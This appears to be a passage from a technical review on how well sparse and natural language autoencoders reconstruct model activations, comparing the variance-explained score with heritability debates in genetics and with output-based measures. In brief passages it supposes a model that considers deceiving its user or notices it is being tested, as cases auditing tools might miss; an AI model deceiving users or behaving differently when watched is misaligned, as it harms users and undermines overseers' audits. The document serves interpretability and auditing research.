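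Better reconstruction of specialized text also doesn't guarantee better results on a task. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses SAE features to detect text that a language model wrote. SAEs trained for fine-tuned models had much lower reconstruction error than SAEs for the base models, but the base-model SAEs were far better at detection. The reconstruction scores for the fine-tuned models' SAEs come from their own validation sets, so part of their advantage may be that this text was easier to reconstruct.

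*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) runs a similar test on medical search engines, which represent each document as a list of numbers, but measures the quality of the search results instead of the FVE. When the codes for these lists were not sparse, larger codes improved results on the training collection but mostly not on others. With sparse codes, the same size worked best, or tied for best, on every collection. Sparsity may therefore help keep SAEs from fitting their training text too closely, at least in this application.

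### When the model changes

Companies keep training a model after its first version, so an auditor may have a tool that researchers built for an earlier version. Even if the text is the same, the activations come from a different model than the one the tool was built for.

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) gives some reason for optimism. It applies SAEs trained on a model to a compressed version of that model, with some weights removed. These SAEs reconstructed the new activations nearly as well as SAEs trained on the compressed model. In one variant, the researchers also pruned the SAE, and its explained variance was typically only 2% to 5% lower. However, SAEs may transfer less well after further training, which is supposed to change a model's behavior, while compression is meant to preserve it.

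For natural language autoencoders (NLAs), the evidence is informal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues typically train the NLAs for Claude models on versions from near the start of the later stages of training. They report "good transfer" to other versions, including the original pretrained model, but say they did not study this carefully. They don't give an FVE for each version, which would be an easy way to check the transfer.

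### What the Claude NLAs were trained on

About 95% of the text for the Claude NLAs resembled pretraining data, such as web pages and books. The rest came from transcripts used to train earlier Claude models, which were "off-policy", meaning the model under study had not written the responses. In an audit, by contrast, researchers mostly apply NLAs to transcripts of the model under study acting as an assistant, often over many steps and with tools.

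The scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for these NLAs are therefore mainly scores for pretraining-like text, if the test text had the same composition as the training text. In that case, we could infer little from them about transcripts, as the table of mixtures shows. If transcripts made up 5% of the text, their FVE could be far below the overall figure, or somewhat above it, without changing it much. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave chat data a weight of 50% in reinforcement learning for the NLAs they released for open models. This seems a better match for auditing, but the scores of the open NLAs and the Claude NLAs probably refer to different mixtures as a result.

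Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used so little chat because they thought Claude's summaries for the warm start would introduce less bias for ordinary text, which has no assistant character whose thoughts Claude might invent. This reason doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, which needs no summaries, and they note that developers could give chat more weight at that stage.

The NLAs seem to work on transcripts to some extent. When researchers rewrote test scenarios to make them more realistic, the explanations mentioned testing less often or equally often, as expected. An NLA trained on generic text also picked up a concept that researchers had planted in a model, while an SAE trained on the same text missed it. These results are better evidence about transcripts than any FVE measured on web pages, because they come from the kind of text auditors read.

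### What a local score is good for

An FVE score for a stated population is still a fact about that population, even if the score differs elsewhere. Lu and Bourrat make the same point in defense of heritability. If an NLA scores 0.7 on a large random sample of web pages, it will score about 0.7 on another sample from the same source. Researchers can also use the score to choose between two tools for that kind of text, provided they test both on the same activations.

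Users of the FVE can also check a new population more easily than geneticists, who have to recruit people and measure the trait. An auditor with access to the model can calculate the score for any transcript without knowing what the transcript means. The main obstacle is compute, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A random sample of tokens would be enough to estimate the score.

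The auditor would still have to choose a baseline. If the baseline is the average activation over all kinds of text, the score partly reflects how well the tool captures the fact that the text is a conversation with an assistant. If the baseline is the average over the transcript itself, the score reflects only how well the tool captures differences between moments in the transcript. The second score will usually be lower, but it is closer to what an auditor needs, who has already read the transcript and wants to know what changed inside the model at a particular step. Reporting both scores along with the squared error would help readers distinguish a low score caused by low variance from one caused by poor reconstruction.

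Even a score measured on the right transcripts is an average over their tokens. Suppose an NLA scores 0.9 on a set of transcripts in which the model considers deceiving its user at one token in ten thousand. If the NLA does no better at those tokens than guessing the average activation, and the activations there vary about as much as the others, the failure lowers the overall score by less than 0.0001.

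## Interactions, and the effect of reconstruction errors on a model's output

A tool that reconstructs most of an activation can still miss the part that determines the model's output. Later layers combine the parts of an activation with one another, so a small part may have a large effect, but only when another part is present. Lewontin objected to dividing variance into shares for separate causes because causes often interact in this way. A simple example shows how much these shares can differ from each cause's effect.

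### An output that needs two causes

Suppose an output is 1 when causes A and B are both present and 0 otherwise. A smoke alarm, for example, sounds only if there is smoke and its battery is charged. Let A and B each equal 1 when present and 0 when absent, so that the output is the product AB. If A is present with probability p and B is independently present with probability q, the average output is pq.

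Someone who knows only whether A is present should guess q if it is and 0 if it isn't. This guess differs from the overall average by q(A − p). By the same reasoning, knowing only B moves the guess by p(B − q). The interaction is whatever remains of the output after we subtract the average and these two effects:

AB − pq − q(A − p) − p(B − q) = (A − p)(B − q)

A variable that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a variance of p(1 − p). This gives the variance of each of the three terms. Because A and B are independent, the variances add up to the total variance of the output, which is pq(1 − pq), and dividing by this total gives the shares:

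| Source | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| A | q² · p(1 − p) | q(1 − p) / (1 − pq) |
| B | p² · q(1 − q) | p(1 − q) / (1 − pq) |
| Interaction | p(1 − p) · q(1 − q) | (1 − p)(1 − q) / (1 − pq) |

The shares for four pairs of frequencies are as follows:

| A present | B present | Share of A | Share of B | Share of the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
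| 90% | 90% | 47% | 47% | 5% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% | 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 82% |

Every row uses the same rule, and only the frequencies of the causes differ. In the third row, there is smoke 10% of the time and the battery is charged 90% of the time. Smoke accounts for 89% of the variance in the alarm and the battery for 1%, although the alarm can't sound without both. An engineer who used these figures to decide which parts of the alarm to describe would leave out the battery.

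The second row is misleading in a different way, because A and B account for 95% of the variance without any interaction even though their effects don't simply add up. The best additive formula is 0.9A + 0.9B − 0.81. It gives 0.99 when both causes are present and 0.09 when only one is, which is close to the true values of 1 and 0. When neither is present, it gives −0.81 instead of 0, but that happens only 1% of the time, so the formula still predicts the output well in this population.

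### Interactions between genes

Genes constantly depend on one another. One may switch another on, and proteins from several genes often work as a single complex. Yet searches for epistasis, or interactions between variants of different genes, "hardly identify anything at all", according to *Beneath the surface of the sum*. *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* distinguishes two meanings of the term. Functional epistasis is a chemical interaction in the cell. Statistical epistasis is a departure from additivity in a population, and its size depends on how common the variants are. In the table above, the functional interaction is the same in every row, while the statistical interaction ranges from 5% to 82%.

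*Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits* (Hill, Goddard and Visscher, 2008) uses this dependence on frequency to explain why the genetic variance of most traits seems to be additive. Part of the paper's evidence for additivity comes from twins. If genetic effects are additive and shared surroundings make no difference, identical twins should correlate exactly twice as strongly as fraternal twins. Across 86 traits in Australian twin studies, the average correlation was 0.58 for identical twins and 0.29 for fraternal twins.

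Their explanation is that where a gene varies, one version is usually rare. Additive effects follow a straight line, because each copy of a variant adds the same amount. When the variant is rare, almost nobody has two copies, so nearly everyone has either one copy or none. A straight line can always pass through the averages of two groups, so nearly all the variance counts as additive, whatever effect two copies would have.

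The argument extends to pairs of genes. In one of Hill and colleagues' models, a trait has the value 2 in organisms with two copies of both variants or no copies of either, 0 in organisms with two copies of one and none of the other, and 1 in all the rest. If both variants have a frequency of 50%, neither has any effect on average, and none of the genetic variance is additive. If both have a frequency of 10%, 88% of the genetic variance is additive. When they averaged over the frequencies they would expect in a population of 1,000 for variants that don't affect survival, they got an additive share of 92%.

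Interactions also tend to account for a large share of the variance only when the total variance is small. In the last row of the table above, the interaction accounts for 82% of the variance, but the total variance is about a fifteenth of that in the second row. If a trait were the sum of one output of each kind, interactions would account for about 10% of its variance. There are exceptions, such as a trait that is normal if any one of 100 genes has a single working copy, for which almost none of the variance is additive. Hill and colleagues reply that such a trait would not produce the resemblance between relatives that geneticists observe.

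The best test would compare populations in which certain variants are rare with populations in which the same variants are common. Crossing two inbred lines of maize gives every variant that differs between them a frequency of 50%. In such crosses, the additive share of the genetic variance averaged 0.50, compared with 0.57 in ordinary maize. The share was lower in the crosses, as predicted, but Hill and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive.

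Experiments on yeast don't settle the matter either. In *Genetic interactions contribute less than additive effects to quantitative trait variation in yeast*, Bloom and colleagues (2015) studied thousands of offspring of two strains and found that additive effects accounted for a little over 40% of the variance in traits, and interactions between pairs of genes for about 9%. Rarity can't explain why the contribution from interactions was small, since variants in a cross of two strains are about equally common. But *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits*, a newer study with more than two parent strains, reports that genetic differences of all kinds accounted for 95% to 99% of the variance in growth under ten conditions, and additive effects for only 38% to 76%.

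### What additive variance can and cannot reveal

Hill and colleagues conclude that interactions between genes rarely produce much interaction variance. Huang and Mackay (2016) argue in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* that low interaction variance does not show that genes hardly interact. This is because the standard analysis first assigns as much variance as possible to additive effects, and only the remainder can count as interaction.

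The example of A and B shows why the order matters. Suppose the output is A + B, a count with no interaction, and each cause is present 90% of the time. A single variable that is 1 when both causes are present and 0 otherwise accounts for 95% of the output's variance. A researcher who fitted this variable first would conclude that the output depends almost entirely on the combination of A and B.

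Huang and Mackay did much the same with the heights of 5,497 people of European ancestry. In one analysis, they modeled every variant on the guess that its rarer version has an effect only when a person carries two copies. In another, they combined variants into random pairs. Both analyses attributed a substantial share of the variance in height to these effects, even more than the standard analysis attributed to additive effects. A large additive share isn't evidence that genes act additively, for the same reason that these results aren't evidence that height depends on random pairs of variants.

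Huang and Mackay don't want geneticists to abandon additive variance, and they say their own alternatives have no practical use. Additive variance still predicts the response to selection and how closely relatives resemble one another. Hill and colleagues also advise breeders to keep selecting on additive effects. These are strong reasons to use the additive model for prediction. *Open problems in human trait genetics* describes the related view that linear models approximate a more complicated biology well enough, but criticizes how often researchers now take this for granted.

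The approximation can also distort the estimate of heritability. In *The mystery of missing heritability*, Zuk, Hechter and colleagues (2012) consider traits that depend on whichever of several inputs is lowest, as a factory's output may depend on its scarcest part. The trait is not additive, even though each input is. In their example with four inputs, identical twins correlate at 0.624 and fraternal twins at 0.354, so the usual formula of doubling the difference gives a heritability of 54%. The additive effects of all the variants account for only 25.4% of the variance, so geneticists who had found every variant would think they were still missing more than half of the heritability.

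The formula goes wrong because fraternal twins share half of the variants but fewer of the combinations. They share only a quarter of the variance from interactions between two genes, so doubling the difference counts that variance 2 × (1 − 1/4), or one and a half times. This overcount could be large for some diseases. At the time, the 71 genetic regions known to be associated with Crohn's disease explained 21.5% of its estimated heritability. If the disease depends on three inputs in this way, interactions could account for 80% of the apparently missing heritability, and detecting them might take a sample of about 500,000 people.

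Real traits may not work like this. The twin correlations in the example with four inputs look like those of an additive trait with some influence from a shared home, so nobody would detect the interactions from them. Hill and colleagues had considered whether shared surroundings and interactions might cancel out in twin data, but thought this unlikely to happen by chance across so many traits. *Assumptions and Properties of Limiting Pathway Models for Analysis of Epistasis in Complex Traits* (Stringer, Derks and colleagues, 2013), which Hill co-wrote, later examined the model and treated the bias in twin estimates as an already known problem that Zuk and colleagues had revisited.

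Auditors have more reason than breeders to worry about interactions. Breeders change a population gradually and can remeasure the additive effects in each generation. Auditors want to know what a model would do under unusual combinations of circumstances, where an additive approximation is least accurate.

### From an error in the activation to a change in the output

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits an activation into a reconstruction and an error, and later layers may combine the two as the alarm combines smoke and battery power. Equal errors can have unequal effects even without an interaction. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log on small models, explains this with a standard approximation. If δ is the difference between the reconstruction and the activation, then for small errors:

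change in loss ≈ g · δ

Here g is a list of how much the model's prediction loss changes per unit change in each number of the activation. The dot means we multiply the matching entries of the two lists and add the results.

An error of 3 along a direction in which the loss changes by 0.01 per unit adds 0.03 to the loss. An error of 0.1 along a direction in which the loss changes by 5 per unit adds 0.5. The first error is 900 times as large when squared, so it lowers the fraction of variance explained (FVE) 900 times as much, but it raises the loss only about a seventeenth as much. The FVE would reliably indicate how much a tool's errors raise the loss only if the loss changed at a similar rate along all the directions in which the tool makes errors.

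### Loss recovered and its baseline

Researchers can measure the damage directly by running the model with reconstructions in place of the real activations. They usually summarize the result as loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_rebuilt) / (L_deleted − L_original)

L_original is the normal loss, L_rebuilt is the loss with the reconstructions, and L_deleted is the loss with every activation set to zero. A score of 1 means the reconstructions are as good as the originals for predicting text, and a score of 0 means they are no better than zeros.

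Loss recovered is flattering because its baseline is so poor. A language model predicts extremely badly when all its activations at one layer are deleted, so almost any reconstruction looks good in comparison. Suppose the loss is 2 normally, 12 after deletion and 3 with the reconstructions. Loss recovered is then 9/10, or 90%. But the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token, so a rise from 2 to 3 means that this probability typically falls from about 14% to 5%. If the researchers had instead replaced the activations with their average, and the loss had been 7, the same SAE would have recovered 80%.

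In 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI suggested a more demanding scale, based on how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model to the same loss as the model with reconstructions. This works because the loss of language models falls fairly regularly as training compute increases. When they inserted an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries into GPT-4, the loss recovered was about 98%, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

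Both figures describe the same SAE, and the second is a useful corrective to the first, but it shouldn't be taken too literally. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so even a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large reduction in compute. A large model with errors in one layer also differs from a small model with the same loss, because it may still contain information that the small model lacks. Converting loss to compute also requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute, which many researchers don't have.

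Loss is also a limited measure of damage because it depends only on the probability of the correct token. If a model gives that token a probability of 30% both before and after the replacement, the loss is the same even if the other 70% has moved to different tokens. For this reason, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens before and after the replacement and is zero only if they are identical.

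Both loss and KL divergence are usually averaged over many tokens, so they can miss an interaction whose causes rarely vary together. Suppose a model answers a question truthfully only if it knows the answer and has no reason to mislead the user. It knows the answer half the time and, independently, has a reason to mislead 1% of the time. A tool perfectly reconstructs whether the model knows the answer, but always outputs the average for whether it has a reason to mislead. If these two facts correspond to perpendicular directions of equal length, the tool's FVE is 0.96. With the tool's reconstructions in place, the model would behave normally except in the 0.5% of cases when it knows the answer and would otherwise have misled the user.

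### High scores with damaged outputs

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* gives examples of SAEs that have a high FVE but whose reconstructions greatly increase a model's loss. The log's SAEs were trained on middle layers of two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, and could use only eight dictionary entries at a time. The larger model's SAE had an FVE of 0.96, but using its reconstructions raised the model's loss by about 76%. Using reconstructions from the smaller model's SAE, which had an FVE of only 0.81, raised that model's loss by 66%.

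The 410-million-parameter model scored higher mostly because its activations had more variance. Its squared error per token was 3.7 times as large as the smaller model's, but its variance was 18 times as large, so the ratio of error to variance was lower. Nearly all of this variance lay along a single direction, as it does in other models with massive activations. Measures that don't divide by the variance gave a different result. Cosine similarity, for instance, was lower for the larger model, at 0.81 compared with 0.86.

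These figures have several caveats, most of which appear in the log. The difference in damage between the two models is well within measurement uncertainty, although its direction was the same at all six sparsity levels tested. More seriously, the author trained each SAE on only 10 million tokens, which is very little. Training the smaller model's SAE on 50 million tokens raised its FVE only from 0.81 to 0.86, but halved the increase in loss from 66% to 33%. With 32 active entries and 100 million tokens, reconstructions raised the loss by 8% in the larger model and 10% in the smaller one, so the larger model no longer fared worse.

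The caveats weaken the claim that SAEs do more damage in larger models, but they do little to improve the case for FVE as a measure of damage, since the harm halved when the FVE improved by 0.06. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a more extreme case in better-trained SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B, where removing the dominant direction cut the harm by 44% while the FVE barely changed.

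The mismatch also occurs in diffusion language models, which fill in many missing tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. *DLM-Scope* (2026) took SAEs trained on two versions of one such model, Dream, and inserted both into the original version. Differences in variance explained did not always lead to proportional differences in loss, though in the middle layers the two SAEs were closely matched on both measures.

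The FVE and the damage can still be related. In the Pythia experiments, they were strongly correlated in early layers across SAEs of all sparsity levels. Allowing more entries to be active will usually improve both, but nobody can work out the size of one improvement from the size of the other without running the model.

### Errors compared with random errors of the same size

In 2024, Wes Gurnee tested whether the direction of an SAE's errors affects a model's output, apart from their size. He replaced activations in GPT-2 with either their SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original. Both replacements have the same squared error, so they count equally against the FVE. The SAE reconstructions changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence roughly two to four and a half times as high. The gap remained when he replaced the activation at only one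 token, so it wasn't just a result of similar errors accumulating over a passage. He called the errors pathological because training seemed to have made them more damaging than random errors of the same size.

*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) showed that much of this gap depends on how the random errors are chosen. An activation in this version of GPT-2 has 768 numbers, and Gurnee's random errors were equally likely to point in any direction in that space. Real activations vary a lot along some directions and very little along others. Most of a random error like this therefore lies along directions the model seldom uses, so it is not surprising that it does little harm.

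They instead took the difference between two random activations with the same pattern of variation as real ones, and moved the original activation along that difference. They also tried the difference between two real activations from other texts. Both kinds of error had much larger effects than purely random errors, and these effects were generally close to those of the SAE's errors. At layer 6, where they did most of their experiments, the effects were nearly the same. At other layers the match was sometimes poor, and they could not explain why.

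This result partly supports the FVE. Where the match is close, an SAE's errors do about as much damage as their size would suggest, when compared with realistic errors. But it also means that the errors aren't harmless noise that training has pushed into unused directions. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error, which is more evidence that the errors have structure.

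Another re-examination, *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), moved an activation step by step toward either the activation from another text or the SAE's reconstruction of that activation. GPT-2's output changed abruptly in both cases, only slightly later for the reconstruction. This is reassuring about the SAE, but the test is mild. If a reconstruction is reasonably accurate, the path toward it runs close to the path toward the original, so the two should have similar effects for most of the way.

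An error's effect also isn't proportional to its size. When Lee and Heimersheim gradually increased an error, the output typically changed very little at first and then much faster. A small improvement to a tool could therefore greatly reduce the effect of its errors if they are just beyond the range where the output barely changes, but would make almost no difference if they are well within it.

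End-to-end SAEs are trained to keep the model's predictions the same when their reconstructions replace the activations. Lee and Heimersheim note that these SAEs generally have high squared error and low KL divergence, so by the FVE they would look worse than ordinary SAEs that change the predictions more. Yet moving an activation along one of their features didn't affect GPT-2 more than moving it along a feature of an ordinary SAE, so an SAE that better preserves the output as a whole doesn't necessarily have more influential features.

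### Editing an explanation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) allow a more specific test, because researchers can edit an explanation and see whether the model's behavior changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 completed with "rabbit". They took the explanation from the line break and rewrote everything connected with the rhyme, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor then built one activation from the original explanation and another from the edited one. The researchers subtracted the first from the second, scaled the difference and added it to the model's real activation at the line break.

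When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, and some of the successful completions were strange, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

The researchers also tried a more direct method, replacing the real activation with the one the reconstructor had built from the edited explanation, scaled to the original length. This did not change Opus 4.6's behavior. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same kind of replacement consistently led to "mouse". The NLA used there was trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning of the rhyme.

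Adding the difference between two reconstructions can succeed even when the reconstructions are fairly poor, as long as the edit changes the reconstruction in the right direction. The real activation stays in place, including everything the explanation missed, and any error the two reconstructions share cancels in the subtraction. Replacing the activation with a reconstruction discards whatever the reconstructor failed to rebuild, which for the Claude NLAs is 20% to 40% of the variance on average.

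Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the replacement may have failed because the reconstruction was imperfect, or because the plan matters more at another layer or is spread over several tokens. The plan's location seems more likely than the missing variance to be the main reason. If the only problem were an inaccurate activation, we would expect it to disrupt the rhyme somehow, but the model apparently carried on as before. It may have recovered the plan from activations at other positions, which the researchers had left alone. If so, a more accurate NLA at the same layer and token might also have failed.

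Another possible objection to the successful edits is that the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the added difference might have made that word more likely without affecting any plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula in its instructions that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number without the formula, and almost always gave an even one with it. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of the activation at a token at the end of the formula, averaged the resulting differences, and added the average to that activation.

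The model then gave odd numbers more often, and every answer was a number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the answer to give, so this is better evidence that the explanation had captured something the model used in choosing. However, the model's preference for even numbers changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

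The comparison in this experiment may also have been too easy to beat. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their edit worked better than adding a random direction. If that direction was equally likely to point anywhere, Lee and Heimersheim's results suggest that adding it would have had little effect on any model. A better comparison would be to add the difference produced by editing an unrelated part of the same explanation, since real activations would also vary in that direction.

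## Whether features that reconstruct well are the model's own

The dictionary entries of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) may not be directions the model uses, even if the SAE reconstructs activations so accurately that the model's output doesn't change. Later layers receive only the sum of the active entries, and many different sets of directions can produce the same sum.

### Two dictionaries for the same activations

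Suppose a model has one direction for how legal a text is and another for how formal it is. We can write its activations as pairs of numbers, so that (4, 2) means 4 units of "legal" and 2 units of "formal". A pure dictionary with the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) matches the model's own directions. A mixed dictionary has the entries (2, 1) and (1, 2), each of which combines the two concepts. Both dictionaries rebuild these three activations exactly:

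| Activation | Scores in the pure dictionary | Scores in the mixed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| (4, 2) | 4 and 2 | 2 and 0 |
| (5, 4) | 5 and 4 | 2 and 1 |

The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 in both cases. The mixed dictionary is slightly sparser because it needs only one entry for (4, 2), so SAE training might well favor it. A researcher would probably label its first entry "legal" without noticing that it also contains some formality.

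The dictionaries differ in how well they reconstruct texts that have one property without the other. A casual chat about a court case might have the activation (3, 0), which the mixed dictionary can rebuild only with scores of 2 and −1. SAE scores normally can't be negative, and without negative scores its closest reconstruction has a squared error of 1.8. But if only one text in a thousand were like this, and the rest were spread evenly over the activations in the table, the mixed dictionary would still have an FVE of about 0.999. If there were no such texts, reconstruction could not show which dictionary has the model's own features. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together without further assumptions.

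### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of the directions a language model uses, so we can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. The researchers drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four SAE designs on these activations, each with 3,200 dictionary entries and about 20 active at a time, matching the number and sparsity of the true features.

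For each true feature, they found the dictionary entry with the highest cosine similarity to it. They counted the feature as recovered if that similarity was above 0.8, an angle of less than 37 degrees. This test is fairly lenient, because the match doesn't have to be exact and one entry can be the best match for several features.

When all the features were equally common, three of the designs had an FVE of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs had an FVE of around 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

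The realistic version is less damning for the FVE than its low recovery rate suggests. Given those frequencies, the most common 9% of features make up about 59% of all occurrences and roughly the same share of the variance. An SAE that found only these features would have a respectable FVE, and the recovery rate is so low partly because it counts a rare feature as much as a common one. The version with equal frequencies is more troubling, because the SAEs explained two-thirds of the variance with directions that almost never matched the true ones.

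Real activations may be different, because the artificial features were independent of one another, while concepts in text tend to occur together. Korznikov and colleagues think correlations would only make recovery harder. They also ran the four designs on a benchmark with correlated features, where a TopK SAE with 20 active entries and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 had almost the same FVE, 0.90 and 0.89. The average similarity between a true feature and its best match was 0.64 for the TopK SAE and 0.49 for the BatchTopK SAE. But when the number of active entries was the same, designs with a higher FVE nearly always recovered features better, so FVE was of some use for ranking them.

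TopK's success didn't carry over to real activations, and Korznikov and colleagues call it an artifact of the simplified setup. They may be right, but then the other designs' failures could be artifacts too. SAEs do better in other synthetic tests. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a dictionary-learning method had an initial agreement of 0.87 with the true features when it started from a trained TopK SAE, and 0.30 when it started from random directions. Shi, Li and colleagues warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that recovery rates from different studies reflect different data and matching rules, so there is no general recovery rate for SAEs.

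### Random directions on real activations

On real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with SAEs that were partly prevented from learning. One baseline had a frozen decoder, so its dictionary was a set of random directions that never changed during training. Another had a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions could change, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A third had a frozen encoder, so its dictionary was learned, but the directions that determine when each entry becomes active were random and fixed.

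They tested whether a classifier could identify a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from a single dictionary entry. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. They also tried to edit facts by changing the scores of entries, for example so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The editing score is the average of success at changing the intended fact and success at leaving the others alone. The results for BatchTopK SAEs at a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active entries, were as follows:

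| SAE | FVE | Classification | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

A language model could also describe the soft-frozen SAE's entries almost as well as the trained SAE's, scoring 0.88 on the former and 0.90 on the latter. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every test. The close result for classification comes from the frozen decoder, and the one for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The frozen decoder's editing score of 0.55 is poor, because an edit that did nothing would score 0.5 by leaving every other fact alone.

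The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, while two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a soft-frozen direction has essentially no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with a given true feature, but it can still get much closer to one than a random direction typically would. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68, and with a completely frozen decoder it was about 0.56. The learned part of the directions therefore seems to matter for editing.

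The FVE distinguishes trained SAEs from the baselines surprisingly well. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, trained SAEs had a significantly higher FVE in all 30 comparisons, but did significantly better in only 21 for classification and 20 for editing. With three training runs per SAE, the remaining classification and editing comparisons may have been too noisy to show a difference. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin found that even the most reliable test in a standard SAE benchmark has trouble distinguishing variants of the same design.

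*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded in an earlier abstract that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The latest version concludes only that the usual metrics can't establish that an SAE has found meaningful features, a narrower claim that fits the evidence much better.

Direct replies are scarce. In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) trained six SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, two of them soft-frozen, and measured how much the output changed when single features were switched off. Researchers usually measure this at the token where a feature is most active, but that token differs from one SAE to another. When Noël measured all six SAEs at the same tokens, nearly all of their apparent differences on individual features disappeared. Including or dropping special tokens can also reverse the result of such a comparison. Shi and colleagues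 report that frozen dictionaries do clearly worse than trained ones when a few edits have to reproduce a specific change in a model's behavior, so a demanding enough test can apparently distinguish the two.

### Features of a model that has learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used a random model instead of a random dictionary. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of the same models with random weights. They then had a language model describe a sample of features from each SAE, and measured how well the descriptions predicted where each feature was active.

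The scores for trained and random models were often similar, particularly for the largest model, and so were the FVEs. Since an SAE can reach about as high an FVE on a model that has learned nothing, a high FVE can't by itself show how much of a model's learned computation the SAE has captured.

The random models' features still had some meaning. Random weights turn the same token into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can find a feature for a particular word. When Heap and colleagues gave the model a fresh random input for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation, the descriptions did little better than chance and the FVE was often far lower. Features from random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every layer, while those from trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The standard scores did not reflect this difference.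 Heap and colleagues add that SAEs may well capture more from trained models than from random ones. A forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, relays a reply from other interpretability researchers, who accept the results but attribute them partly to the method of generating descriptions.

Random models do much worse on tests of what a model has to work out. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on models trained to predict chess moves, in which researchers tried to reconstruct the board position from SAE features. The best SAEs scored 0.85 for a trained model and 0.01 for a random one. But some properties were easy to get without any learning. A simple classifier could read castling rights from a random model with a score of 0.89, because castling rights are correlated with the number of moves played.

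### Features that change from run to run

If SAEs found the model's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other, maximizing the overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to those of the same partner.

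In Pythia-160M, with about 32,000 entries per dictionary, 42% of features were shared, compared with only 30% in Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 entries. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so a single training run can miss interpretable features.

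Overlap depends on the design, and older designs that penalize the scores are more consistent than top-k designs. Massive activations cause some of the instability, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* showed for the features ranked most important, but many features vary for other reasons.

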